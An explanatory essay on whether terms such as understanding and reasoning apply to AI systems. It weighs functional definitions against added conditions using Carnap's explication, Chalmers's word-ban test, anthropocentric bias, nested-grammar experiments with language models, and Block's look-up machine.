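# Defining Understanding, Reasoning and Situational Awareness in AI Systems: Functional Definitions and Extra Conditions

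## What does it mean to define understanding or reasoning functionally?

Engineers and philosophers now apply the psychological terms "understanding", "reasoning" and "situational awareness" to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, together with its ability to act on that knowledge. People who agree on everything a system does often disagree about whether these terms fit it, because they define the terms differently. A functional definition explains a mental term by what a system can do, or by the causal role its states play, whatever the system is made of. Rival definitions add an extra condition to the functional one, such as conscious experience or contact with the world.

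A small physics experiment shows that functional definitions can disagree about the same system. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict where a planet would go next, even in solar systems absent from its training. The researchers then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force acting on the planet. Its force predictions were poor. The formula that best fitted them looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, and a different subset of the data gave a different formula.

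People who agree on all the data can still disagree about whether this network understands planetary motion, because they may define understanding differently. The network understands it if that means making correct predictions, but not if it means being able to apply what it learned to a closely related problem. A third definition depends on what is inside the network, which Vafa and colleagues did not examine because they chose to study behaviour. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) did examine the insides of similar transformers. Those given a long stretch of the planet's past path learned a model like Kepler's, which describes orbits as ellipses, while those given only two positions at a time learned a model like Newton's, which derives the ellipses from a force. Vafa and colleagues' network read long sequences, so by this third definition it probably understands the shape of orbits but not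 their cause.

### Language models and reasoning models

Most of the argument is about language models. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, $P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$. To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text.

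*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. During pretraining, the network processes text, often trillions of words, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train the model further on sample conversations and then on human rankings of its answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that posttraining changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so the finished product is not a base model with a filter in front.

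A reasoning model has had further posttraining that teaches it to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token of that text becomes input for the next, so the model can solve problems that need more serial steps than a single pass through the network allows. Reasoning models consistently beat ordinary language models on reasoning tasks. Whether the written steps reflect the process that produced the answer is a separate dispute.

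### Three senses of "functional"

"Functional" is ambiguous. In the output sense, a system understands something if it gives the right outputs on a test. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with this definition using two invented systems that report how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements and scores 83% on a test. EQUATION computes half of *g* times the time squared, ignoring air resistance, and scores 76%. By the output sense alone, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION does.

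Few people want that result, and the usual fix is to require a capacity that holds across a wide range of untested cases. EQUATION can give an answer for a time that is missing from the table, but LOOK-UP can't. Lin's "functional understanding" is a capacity of this kind, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. However, no finite test covers the whole range, so the tester has to sample it cleverly.

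Vafa and colleagues found one way to do so. They refit a network again and again to small invented datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the system (the position on a game board, say), and they watch how it fills in the gaps. If two inputs $X_i$ and $X_j$ share a state, the network's predictions for them should match, which gives the score

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\left(\hat{m}_D(X_i) = \hat{m}_D(X_j)\right) \mid \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\right],$$

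where $\hat{m}_D$ is the network after fitting to dataset $D$ and $\phi$ maps an input to its state. A second score checks that inputs with different states usually get different predictions. Both are needed, since a network that gave one answer to everything would do perfectly on the first and fail the second. When the team tried this on transformers trained on the board game Othello, the networks' guesses tended to follow the set of legal next moves and not the board itself. Two different boards that allow the same moves looked alike to them.

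In the causal-role sense, a system understands if it has internal states that carry the relevant information and those states steer its behaviour in the right way. Millière and Buckner describe how to test both conditions, using grammar as an example. Researchers train a simple classifier to detect from the network's activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers erase the information and see whether the model starts to write verbs that disagree with their subjects.

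Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in photographs. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and someone asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat this as evidence for a functional analogue of having a concept, because the pattern drives the output and does not merely accompany it. That seems right, but ten times the normal maximum is far from ordinary use, so the experiment is better evidence that the pattern can steer the model than of how it does so at normal levels.

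Some definitions combine the senses. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands a property of a target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles link that model to the target, and the whole supports reliable prediction. Freeborn concludes that deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. Ability-based and model-based accounts of understanding differ on which sense the definition should rest on.

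Functionalism is a much stronger claim than any of the three. It holds that every mental state, including pain and the look of red, is the state it is because of its causal role. A philosopher can define reasoning by what it does and also hold that nothing feels pain without a living body. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) adopts a limited position of this kind, called "epistemic functionalism", which applies the words of epistemology to language models literally, by functional criteria, without taking a position on whether the models have experiences.

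The same work illustrates why a functional definition still has to name the function. Chacón Sartori had a language model tune a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and explain each choice. Its actions helped 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. On a second task, adjusting the settings for training a neural network, its actions helped 60% of the time and 90% of its explanations matched. The explanation score is rough because it gives credit when a measurement moves the right way by chance, but Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty at 10 to 15 points, which is too little to undo the reversal. Anyone who asks whether the model "functionally understands" compilers therefore has to specify whether they mean acting or explaining.

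### Four kinds of extra condition

A condition is necessary if nothing qualifies without meeting it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough to qualify. *From Kepler to Newton*, for instance, treats prediction as necessary but not sufficient for a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some domain and guides the system's behaviour. Anyone who adds a condition to a functional definition is therefore claiming that the functional part is not sufficient and that the added condition is necessary.

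In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. It runs to roughly 250,000 pages, according to Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that it is a proof, because their definition requires a proof to give human beings insight and understanding. If every line is correct, whether it counts as a proof depends on that added condition.

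The conditions that people add to understanding and reasoning mostly concern one of four things.

Chen and colleagues cite a remark by the philosopher Stephen Turner about a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. On this view, the daughter might use the word correctly and still lack the experience needed to understand it.

**Connection to the world.** Chen and colleagues also describe an AI therapist that gets to know a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Sessions with another patient, Alex B., would have left the system in exactly the same internal state, but it has never met Alex B. If the system understands Alex but not Alex B., the only difference is in its history. No test of its behaviour or inspection of its network could reveal that difference.

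Some philosophers count a step as an inference only if it operates on sentence-like representations and follows a logical rule. On this view, a system that reached the same conclusions by comparing mental maps would not be making inferences. This condition on the kind of internal process is easy to confuse with the causal-role sense of "functional", since both concern internal states. But a causal-role definition specifies what those states do and leaves their format open.

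Millière and Buckner discuss a demanding account on which a subject reasons when she changes her mind, revising some of her beliefs or intentions in light of others that she holds as reasons. On this account, a system with no beliefs or intentions cannot reason, even if it produces good proofs.

The sorting is useful because the four kinds call for different evidence. Records of training and use bear on a system's connection to the world, and interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of networks, bears on its processes. Assessing agency requires first settling whether the system has beliefs. Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted measure of experience.

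### Competence and performance

Even with a fixed definition, a test result can mislead. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the way that ability shows on a particular occasion. A model may pass a test without having the ability, because the test items were in its training data or because a shallow cue happened to correlate with the right answer. It may also have the ability and fail for unrelated reasons.

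Keller and Eisenmann recount how researchers tested language models for theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe. GPT-4, an OpenAI model now long superseded, matched humans on standard tests of whether one can follow another person's false belief, but those tests had probably been in its training data. Michal Kosinski therefore used forty newly written tests, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman then altered the classic puzzle in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", making the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn. The older GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person would believe the bag contained chocolate.

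That looks like a missing competence, and Ullman took it as one. But when a later team told the models explicitly what a transparent bag implies, many of the errors disappeared. The models seem to have lacked some knowledge about bags more than a grasp of belief. This result isn't conclusive, because such a hint also makes the puzzle easier. Still, a single failed item or passed benchmark is weak evidence of whether a model has an ability.

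All this assumes the capacity sense or the causal-role sense. Under a pure output definition, a system has no ability beyond its score, so the score cannot overstate or understate what the system can do.

### "It only predicts the next word"

Millière and Buckner find a "redescription fallacy" in the popular argument that language models cannot understand or reason because they only predict the next word. The argument ignores posttraining, which optimises the model for things other than predicting text. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Their earlier *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says the argument lacks evidence that a next-word predictor is inherently unable to understand or reason. Complexity theory can supply evidence of this kind, because it sets provable limits on what transformers can compute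 under given constraints. But those limits cover particular problems, and some no longer apply once a model may write out intermediate steps.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why someone who reduces an LLM to a next token predictor shouldn't go further and call it a mere number cruncher, since it runs on linear algebra. They answer that it counts as a predictor because training optimised it for prediction, and that the same logic applies to answering questions, which posttraining optimised it to do. They compare Play-Doh with WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers reworked it for children. WD-40, in their view, remains a water displacer however many people use it as a lubricant, because nobody reformulated it for that purpose.

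The analogy doesn't help with a base model, which has had no posttraining. Another of their arguments works better. Suppose one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact cannot explain why the first is no help with whisking an egg. Murray Shanahan, whom they quote to represent the opposing view, insists that next-token prediction is simply an engineering fact about these systems. He adds that it is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before, which concedes most of what his critics need.

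How a network makes its predictions is an empirical question. Keller and Eisenmann report that when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they could trace two steps inside the model, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The model used an intermediate conclusion to predict a word. Vafa and colleagues looked for Newton's law in the behaviour of their planetary transformer, which was also a sequence predictor, and found a patchwork of rules of thumb instead.

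## How can one tell whether a condition in a definition is needed?

Experiments can test whether a network computes an intermediate step on the way to an answer, but whether "reasoning" requires such a step is a question of definition, which more data about the network won't settle. The choice of definition still isn't arbitrary, because philosophers have developed ways of arguing about definitions, which also work for more ordinary words.

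### Carnap's explication

Rudolf Carnap, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, held that a definition can be better or worse without being true or false. His method, explication, is "the transformation of an inexact, prescientific concept" into an exact one (quoted in De Benedetto 2023). Carnap judged the new concept by four criteria. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most uses. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, which chiefly meant that it appears in many general laws. It should also be simple, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that simplicity only decides between candidates that do well on the other three criteria.

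Carnap deliberately made similarity a loose requirement. His example was "fish", a word people once applied to whales because whales live in the sea and have fins. Zoologists excluded whales because the narrower concept let them say far more that was true of every member.

Now take the question of whether flying requires flapping. On one definition, a thing flies if it moves through the air and the air's push on its moving body holds it up. A rival definition adds that its wings must beat. The rival does badly on similarity, because it excludes airliners and even an albatross that soars for hours with barely a wingbeat. (The broader definition has a cost here too, since it leaves out hot-air balloons.) On exactness there is little between them, as "do the wings beat?" is a perfectly clear question. What decides the matter is fruitfulness. The lift on a wing is

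$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho v^2 S C_L,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $S$ the wing's area and $C_L$ a number that depends on its shape and angle. The formula holds for a gliding gull and an airliner alike. Anyone who reserved "flying" for things that flap would need a second word for everything else that obeys the same law.

Carnap thought that the best replacement for some psychological concepts might only sort or rank cases, not measure them numerically. A definition of understanding could therefore be a good explication even if the most precise judgment it supported was a comparison such as "this system understands chemistry better than that one".

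The philosopher P. F. Strawson complained that explication changes the subject. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart. His complaint has force when the question is about the everyday concept. But the everyday concept of understanding developed around people and animals, and it may not be clear whether it applies to a system that writes good proofs and has no body. Anyone deciding whether to rely on that system needs a sharper concept, at least for that decision.

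### Banning the word

David Chalmers, in "Verbal Disputes" (2011), proposes a test for whether a disagreement is about more than a word. The two sides stop using the word and try to state, in the vocabulary that remains, something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

The claim that flying requires flapping can express either a choice of words or a belief about the world, and one can tell which by checking whether any disagreement remains without the word "fly". Two people arguing today about whether an airliner flies could agree, without using the word, that it stays up, that the air supports it and that its wings don't beat, which would leave them nothing to argue about. But a person who said in 1890 that nothing can fly without flapping might have expected that no machine with rigid wings would ever cross the English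 Channel. Others could dispute that prediction without using the word "fly", and Louis Blériot proved it wrong in 1909 by making the crossing.

Most arguments about AI mix disagreements about words with disagreements of substance. In the dispute over whether the new argument for the generalised Riemann hypothesis is a proof, both sides could agree that every line follows from the ones before and that no human being can take it all in. If they stopped using the word "proof", they would still disagree about what mathematicians should value.

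Chalmers discusses a weakness in this method. Some concepts may be so basic that no other words can express what is at stake. If two people disagree about whether a system is conscious, and the ban covers "conscious", "experience", "feel" and every synonym, they may still disagree but have no words left to say how. Failing to find a disagreement they can state without the banned words is therefore good evidence that a dispute about flying is verbal, but much weaker evidence that a dispute about consciousness is.

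### Three tests for an extra condition

These ideas suggest three things to check when someone wants to add a condition to a functional definition.

The prediction test comes from fruitfulness. Imagine two systems that both meet the functional definition, only one of which meets the extra condition. Should we expect them to behave differently in cases that nobody has tried? Write $F$ for everything the functional definition requires, $C$ for the extra condition and $Y$ for how a system does in some new case. The condition passes if

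$$P(Y \mid F, C) \neq P(Y \mid F, \neg C)$$

for some $Y$ that people use the word to predict. The last clause matters because almost any condition predicts something. Flapping predicts how an animal takes off and how much noise it makes, but few people ask whether a thing flies in order to find that out. A better candidate is the difference between EQUATION and LOOK-UP, since knowing that a system computes its answers tells us how it will cope with new cases.

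However, some conditions matter even though they don't help us predict anything about the thing itself. A perfect forgery of a banknote can be spent like a real one, but it is still a forgery because of where it came from. Someone might similarly argue that a certain history or inner experience is part of understanding, whether or not it ever shows. This objection is right, but it shows only that failing the prediction test is not enough by itself to reject a condition.

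The origin of a banknote matters because a central bank has to control how many there are. Under the purpose test, a condition is needed if it matters to the decision for which people use the word. An air traffic controller who wants to know what is flying near the runway doesn't need a definition of flying that requires flapping. A biologist calculating how much food a migrating bird needs might want one, because flapping takes far more energy than gliding. This test goes a little beyond Carnap. Brun (2016) treats explication as the re-engineering of concepts for theoretical purposes and distinguishes it from re-engineering for other purposes, whereas many decisions about AI are practical.

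One objection to the purpose test is that it lets people choose definitions that suit them. A tobacco company, for example, would benefit from a narrow definition of "addictive." A word that changed its meaning with every decision would also be useless for talking to anyone else. Both problems are smaller if people must state their purpose openly, so that others can reject it, and use a different word for each purpose. But people may still disagree about which purpose should come first.

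The parity test, which comes from similarity, is to check whether the people, and often animals, that we already credit with the ability would meet the condition. If they wouldn't, consistency requires us either to drop the condition or to stop crediting them with the ability. For example, people would fail a requirement of error-free logic because they make ordinary logical mistakes.

The most serious objection to parity is that equal treatment can be a mistake when the background differs. An eye chart is a sensible test for drivers, but a phone app that passes it by reading the bottom line shouldn't be allowed to drive. We can learn a lot about a person's sight from whether they can read letters only because we know so much else about people. This is true, but it concerns what a test result is evidence for, while the parity test applies to conditions in a definition. It doesn't require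 anyone to draw the same conclusion from the same score.

A condition that fails both the prediction test and the purpose test is unnecessary, because it excludes cases without improving prediction, explanation or decisions. A condition that fails the parity test holds two kinds of candidate to different standards. There may be a good reason for the difference, but whoever proposes the condition should give it.

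Some philosophers would reject this procedure because they think "understand" works like "gold". People used the word "gold" for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and fool's gold was not gold even then, though people mistook it for gold. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made this point about words for natural kinds, which are groupings that exist in nature whether or not anyone has noticed them. If understanding is a natural kind, we have to discover what it is, and we can't drop a condition from its definition just because the condition is inconvenient.

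I think the best reply is that hidden natures show themselves eventually.

 

Pyrite, the most common fool's gold, is about a quarter as dense as gold and shatters under a hammer blow that would flatten gold. A condition that belongs to the real nature of understanding should likewise pass the prediction test eventually, so the objection works best as advice to be patient. It also leaves open what that nature is, which could be a causal role as easily as a feeling. And sometimes a word turns out not to name a single kind, as when chemists found that "jade" covers two different minerals. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, take a middle course borrowed from the philosopher Ali Boyle. They use human abilities as a template for where to start looking, but don't treat the features of the human case as necessary conditions.

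### Definition or evidence?

The objection that a model "may have memorised the answer" usually questions the evidence for understanding rather than adding a condition to its definition. The person raising it accepts that understanding is an ability to handle new problems, but doubts that a high score demonstrates this ability. Such doubts are often justified. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* cites evidence that GPT-4's training data contained solutions to problems from the programming contest Codeforces, and that on problems that had not leaked, the model did much worse than its reported results. The remedy is to use better problems, which doesn't require changing the definition.

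The same words can express a doubt about the evidence or add a condition to the definition, so it helps to ask the objector what result would change their mind. Someone who doubts the evidence can describe one, such as success on problems written last week. Someone who answers that no result would is adding a condition, and then the three tests apply. For example, a person who says that a system with a stored answer to every possible question still wouldn't understand anything is making a claim about how a system must arrive at its answers, rather than worrying about leaked test items.

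Researchers can ask for weaker or stronger evidence of an ability. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the story of Maxi, whose chocolate is moved from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away. A researcher can check whether a model answers that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, or whether the model's activity encodes Maxi's belief. The strongest check is to alter that encoded belief and see whether the answer changes. On a capacity definition of theory of mind, all three checks test the same ability, and asking for the strongest doesn't make the definition stricter. But a causal-role definition makes the encoded belief part of what the term means, so the third check tests a condition in the definition.

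The eye chart example concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A test can have construct validity for people but not for machines. Someone who points this out about a false-belief test is questioning the test, but hasn't yet made a claim about what theory of mind is.

### Two anthropocentric biases

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in only one direction. In their view, researchers readily say that a model may score well without having an ability, but seldom that it may score badly despite having it. They use the term "anthropocentric bias" for holding models to human standards without adequate justification, and they describe two forms of it.

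Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that when a model fails a test of some ability, it must lack the ability. An animal that ignores a mark on its forehead when it looks in a mirror may not recognise itself, or it may not care about the mark. Similarly, a language model can have an ability but fail a test because of the form of the question. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to the difference between "every child has studied" and "every child have studied": asking it which sentence was better English, and checking which sentence it assigned a higher probability. The probabilities often gave better results. Answering the question requires the ability to talk about grammar as well as sensitivity to it.

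Another obstacle is too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can run its internal processing for more or fewer rounds before it answers. In one test item, someone made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. Asked what was too big, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds but "glow sticks" after more. Nobody had retrained it or reworded the question, so the early answer didn't show that it couldn't solve the problem.

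Mechanistic chauvinism, the other bias, is the assumption that a model lacks the real ability if it succeeds by a different method from ours. If a network adds numbers by an algorithm that no human uses, but gets the right answer for numbers it wasn't trained on, Millière and Rathkopf see no reason to deny that it can add. The prediction test gives the same result, because we have no reason to expect a network to fail on new sums just because its algorithm is strange, as we would if it relied on a memorised table.

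Differences in method can still matter. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports an experiment where people and models rated how natural a sentence sounded, sometimes after seeing a picture. Without a picture, the models' ratings followed the human ones closely, with a correlation of 0.89 for the best model. After a picture, the models' ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, while people's barely changed. Lappin suggests that people filter the picture out and models don't. This difference in processing is real and helps to predict what models will do in a new setting, but it would be chauvinism to conclude from it that the models have no knowledge of English sentences.

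Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the related error of combining a human-centered definition with an exaggerated view of what humans can do. For example, someone might define creativity as producing ideas that owe nothing to earlier ones, and assume that human artists do this. The parity test directly corrects this error, provided that one checks how people actually perform. Researchers who studied how models handle nested sentences found that this check can make a large difference.

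### The nested-grammar comparison

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "are" goes with "keys" and "holds" goes with "man", so the second pair sits inside the first. Many linguists regard the ability to process such nesting as a hallmark of human language.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested an older kind of network on Italian sentences like this. They had found that it used very few units to track whether a distant subject was singular or plural, and predicted that it couldn't track two such subjects at once. Consistent with this, it did worse than chance on the inner verb. The 61 psychology students they tested, who read the sentences one word at a time and had to spot errors, also found the inner verb harder. On the hardest version, the students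 beat chance only marginally (p = 0.028).

The next study, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021), tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI transformer, by checking whether each gave the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the wrong one. The models were nearly perfect on short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red". With three more words after "man", such as "near the cabinet", they fell below chance on the inner verb ("holds") in one condition, where "man" was singular and the nouns on either side were plural. The team concluded that transformers do worse than people on these nested constructions.

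But the people had practiced the task, while GPT-2 got no instructions or examples. Each student judged 540 sentences over two sessions, began each session with 40 training trials, and was told after every answer whether it was right. Andrew Lampinen noticed this mismatch and tested two versions of a later model, Chinchilla, with a few example sentences in the prompt. Lappin reports that with two examples, the 7-billion-weight version did at least as well as the human subjects and beat them on the more complex sentences. The 70-billion-weight version beat them on nearly all the structures, and both versions did better with eight examples.

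*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reports that Lampinen also re-examined the human data and found that, even after training, people were near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures. An untrained person might therefore have done no better than an unprompted model.

Two sentences can hardly teach a network English grammar, so Chinchilla must already have had most of the grammar it used. Chinchilla is also a far better model than GPT-2, so the examples may not fully explain its success. But size alone doesn't explain it either. Millière notes that the much larger GPT-3 failed in the same condition when it had no examples.

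In later experiments, Hardt (*Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, 2025) gave models sentences such as "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy" and asked who saw whom. Each test used 200 sentences. At four levels of nesting, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 19.5% with no examples to 84.5% with five, while that of Meta's Llama 3 70B fell from 45.5% to 9.5%. Nine people who answered similar questions scored 89% at one level, 61% at two and 53% at three. Examples evidently help some models show what they can do and make others less accurate. But Hardt concedes that GPT-4 might be learning the task from the examples rather than revealing an ability it already had.

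Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, give the strongest evidence on the other side. They wrote 9,720 questions about 360 nested sentences. Half the sentences were plausible and half described absurd events, such as mailmen seating waiters or horses trumpeting. A reader who relied on grammar alone should do equally well on both. Without a chain of thought, the three models' accuracy fell from about 80% at one level of nesting to between 24% and 52% at six levels, and the models relied more on plausibility as the nesting deepened. On the easiest questions at six levels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80.9% for plausible sentences and 43.0% for absurd ones.

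The researchers infer that the models abandon structure for shortcuts. The parity test should make us careful about that inference, because people use plausibility too. Psycholinguists have long argued that human readers often settle for a "good enough" interpretation, as Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge. Their human comparison can't settle how people differ, since only three volunteers read each of eight sentences and their accuracy was erratic, rising from 39% at three levels to 72% at four. If a grammatical ability must be unaffected by plausibility, many human readers may lack it.

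Extra computation also changed the result. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a chain of thought first, its scores on those easiest questions rose to 94.6% and 91.9%, and the gap almost closed. On the hardest questions it improved from below 20% to about 60%. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) objects that people's trouble with nested sentences counts as a performance failure because it comes from limits of time and working memory, while there is no reason to think that more of either would change what a language model does. At least for this model, more time made a large difference. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are out of date, but the lesson about matching conditions still applies.

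### Anthropomorphism and Morgan's canon

Anthropomorphism, attributing human qualities without sufficient evidence, is the opposite mistake to anthropocentric bias and deserves as much attention. People are more prone to it with language models than with any earlier machine, because developers train the models on human writing and their output is full of the signs by which we recognise a thinking person. We don't have much reason to believe a parrot that says it is sad, or a network that produces the same words after learning from millions of sad sentences. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that the tendency is deeply ingrained even among researchers.

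Even fair-minded people who accept that irrelevant obstacles can hide an ability can easily start finding an obstacle behind every failure. For example, models did well on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Sceptics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models were bad at. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible. But people also have to keep track of positions, and someone could reasonably regard that as part of solving the puzzle. Researchers can test the defenders' explanation by giving the model a program that does the counting and seeing whether the errors go away. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* argues that claims about performance limits need independent support,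 and adds that researchers often fail to supply it even for humans.

Attempts at parity can also favour the model. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences means it doesn't have to answer questions about grammar, but no one can measure a person's sentence probabilities that way. Millière reports that some linguists reject the comparison for this reason. He replies that the probabilities still show what the model is sensitive to. His reply seems right when the question is whether a model tracks a grammatical distinction, but it is less convincing as a basis for saying that the model outperforms people.

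Looking inside the network doesn't remove the risk, since a researcher may decode "belief" or "intention" from activity that the network never uses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* compares this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond, then working out the word from the ripples.

Psychologists who study animals have a traditional rule against this sort of error. C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that we should never explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will explain it. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony put his head through the railings in many wrong places before happening on the right one, so he could explain the skill by trial and error. A visitor who hadn't seen Tony learn might have thought that he understood latches.

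Morgan's canon was a healthy reaction to a literature full of anecdotes about clever pets, but it has problems as a general rule. It presupposes a ranking of faculties from lower to higher, and it is unclear where a language model's processes would fall in that ranking. The lower explanation also isn't always the simpler one. A memorised table covering every sum a network can do would be enormous, while an algorithm for addition is short. The canon also guards only against overestimating a system's faculties, not against underestimating them. Morgan later allowed appeals to higher processes where there was independent evidence for them. Millière and Rathkopf cite the philosopher Elliott Sober's view that empiricism is the only safeguard we need.

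The canon is more useful for suggesting experiments than for settling a question. Hardt used it this way without naming it. GPT-4 could have answered the nested-sentence questions by taking the two nouns just before the verb. Hardt therefore asked about a verb further out, where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, and then varied the length of the noun phrases so that counting back a fixed number of words would also fail. With 15 examples, GPT-4 still answered every question correctly at three levels of nesting and 63.5% at four. A rule that counted phrases instead of words could pass this test, but such a rule already depends on grammatical structure.

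## Is performing well enough to count as understanding?

Each of Hardt's tests ruled out one shortcut, and a sceptic can always think of another. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a way to judge machines without checking for each possible shortcut. His paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, on any subject the judge likes, and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if the judge often guesses wrong.

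Turing's test is hard because the questioner can choose any subject. Millière and Buckner note that Descartes identified the same difficulty three centuries before Turing. He could imagine a machine that talked, but not one that gave an apt answer to whatever anyone said to it. Language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test.

Turing offered the imitation game as a sufficient but not necessary condition for thinking, since a machine might think in a very unhuman way and lose. Chen and colleagues note that extending his idea to understanding gives an ability-based account, on which a system's understanding consists in how it performs, whatever goes on inside it.

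### Block's look-up machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block published a counterexample to the claim that conversing well is enough for intelligence. Suppose a judge tests a machine by typing to it for an hour, and a team of programmers has stored every sensible conversation that could fit in that time. Each time the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line in it. Block thought this machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, even though it would talk as well as its programmers do.

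Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of strings 20 words long is

$$(10^4)^{20} = 10^{80},$$

which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of those strings are gibberish, and the machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might type, so a fairer estimate counts only the judge's sensible choices. If the judge types 100 words over the whole test and has just ten sensible options for each, there are still $10^{100}$ ways for the conversation to go. That is a hundred billion billion for every atom.

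No real machine could pass a long Turing test by looking up whole conversations, so a pass is good evidence that the machine produces its replies some other way. This gives Turing's defenders some support. But Block was attacking a definition, and a definition has to be right about all possible systems, including those nobody could build. If understanding is just the capacity to reply sensibly for an hour, Block's lookup table understands. Most philosophers who discuss the case agree that it doesn't, and if they are right, how a system arrives at its replies must matter at least a little.

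EQUATION, the formula for falling objects, seems to have a better claim to understanding than LOOK-UP, the table of measurements, even though neither has conscious experience, senses or a body. The example therefore doesn't show that understanding requires any of these. People who argue that it does usually cite John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows written rules for answering messages in a language he can't read.

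So the case supports a fairly minimal condition: a system that understands must produce its answers by a process that uses the same parts for many different cases, instead of storing each answer separately. This condition narrowly passes the prediction test. The table and a good conversationalist do equally well during the hour, but only the conversationalist can continue after it, because the table has no more entries.

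Language models meet the condition. Millière and Buckner report that models memorise some passages word for word, but also produce text found nowhere in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, far too little to store Block's table. More careful sceptics say that the models interpolate, meaning that they handle new cases only when those cases resemble training examples closely enough. This objection concerns the range of what the models can do, and assessing it requires knowing what range understanding calls for.

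### What does grasping add to ability?

Philosophers were arguing about what understanding requires of people well before language models could hold a conversation. Alison Hills, in "Understanding Why" (2015), starts from the difference between knowing why something is so and understanding why. Suppose a father tells his daughter that the bathroom mirror has steamed up because damp air met cold glass. Now she knows why it steamed up, but she may not understand it. On Hills's account, understanding would mean that she can do roughly the following:

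1. follow someone else's explanation of why the mirror steamed up
2. explain it in her own words
3. conclude that the mirror will steam up, given that damp air is meeting cold glass
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, such as a pair of spectacles brought indoors on a winter day
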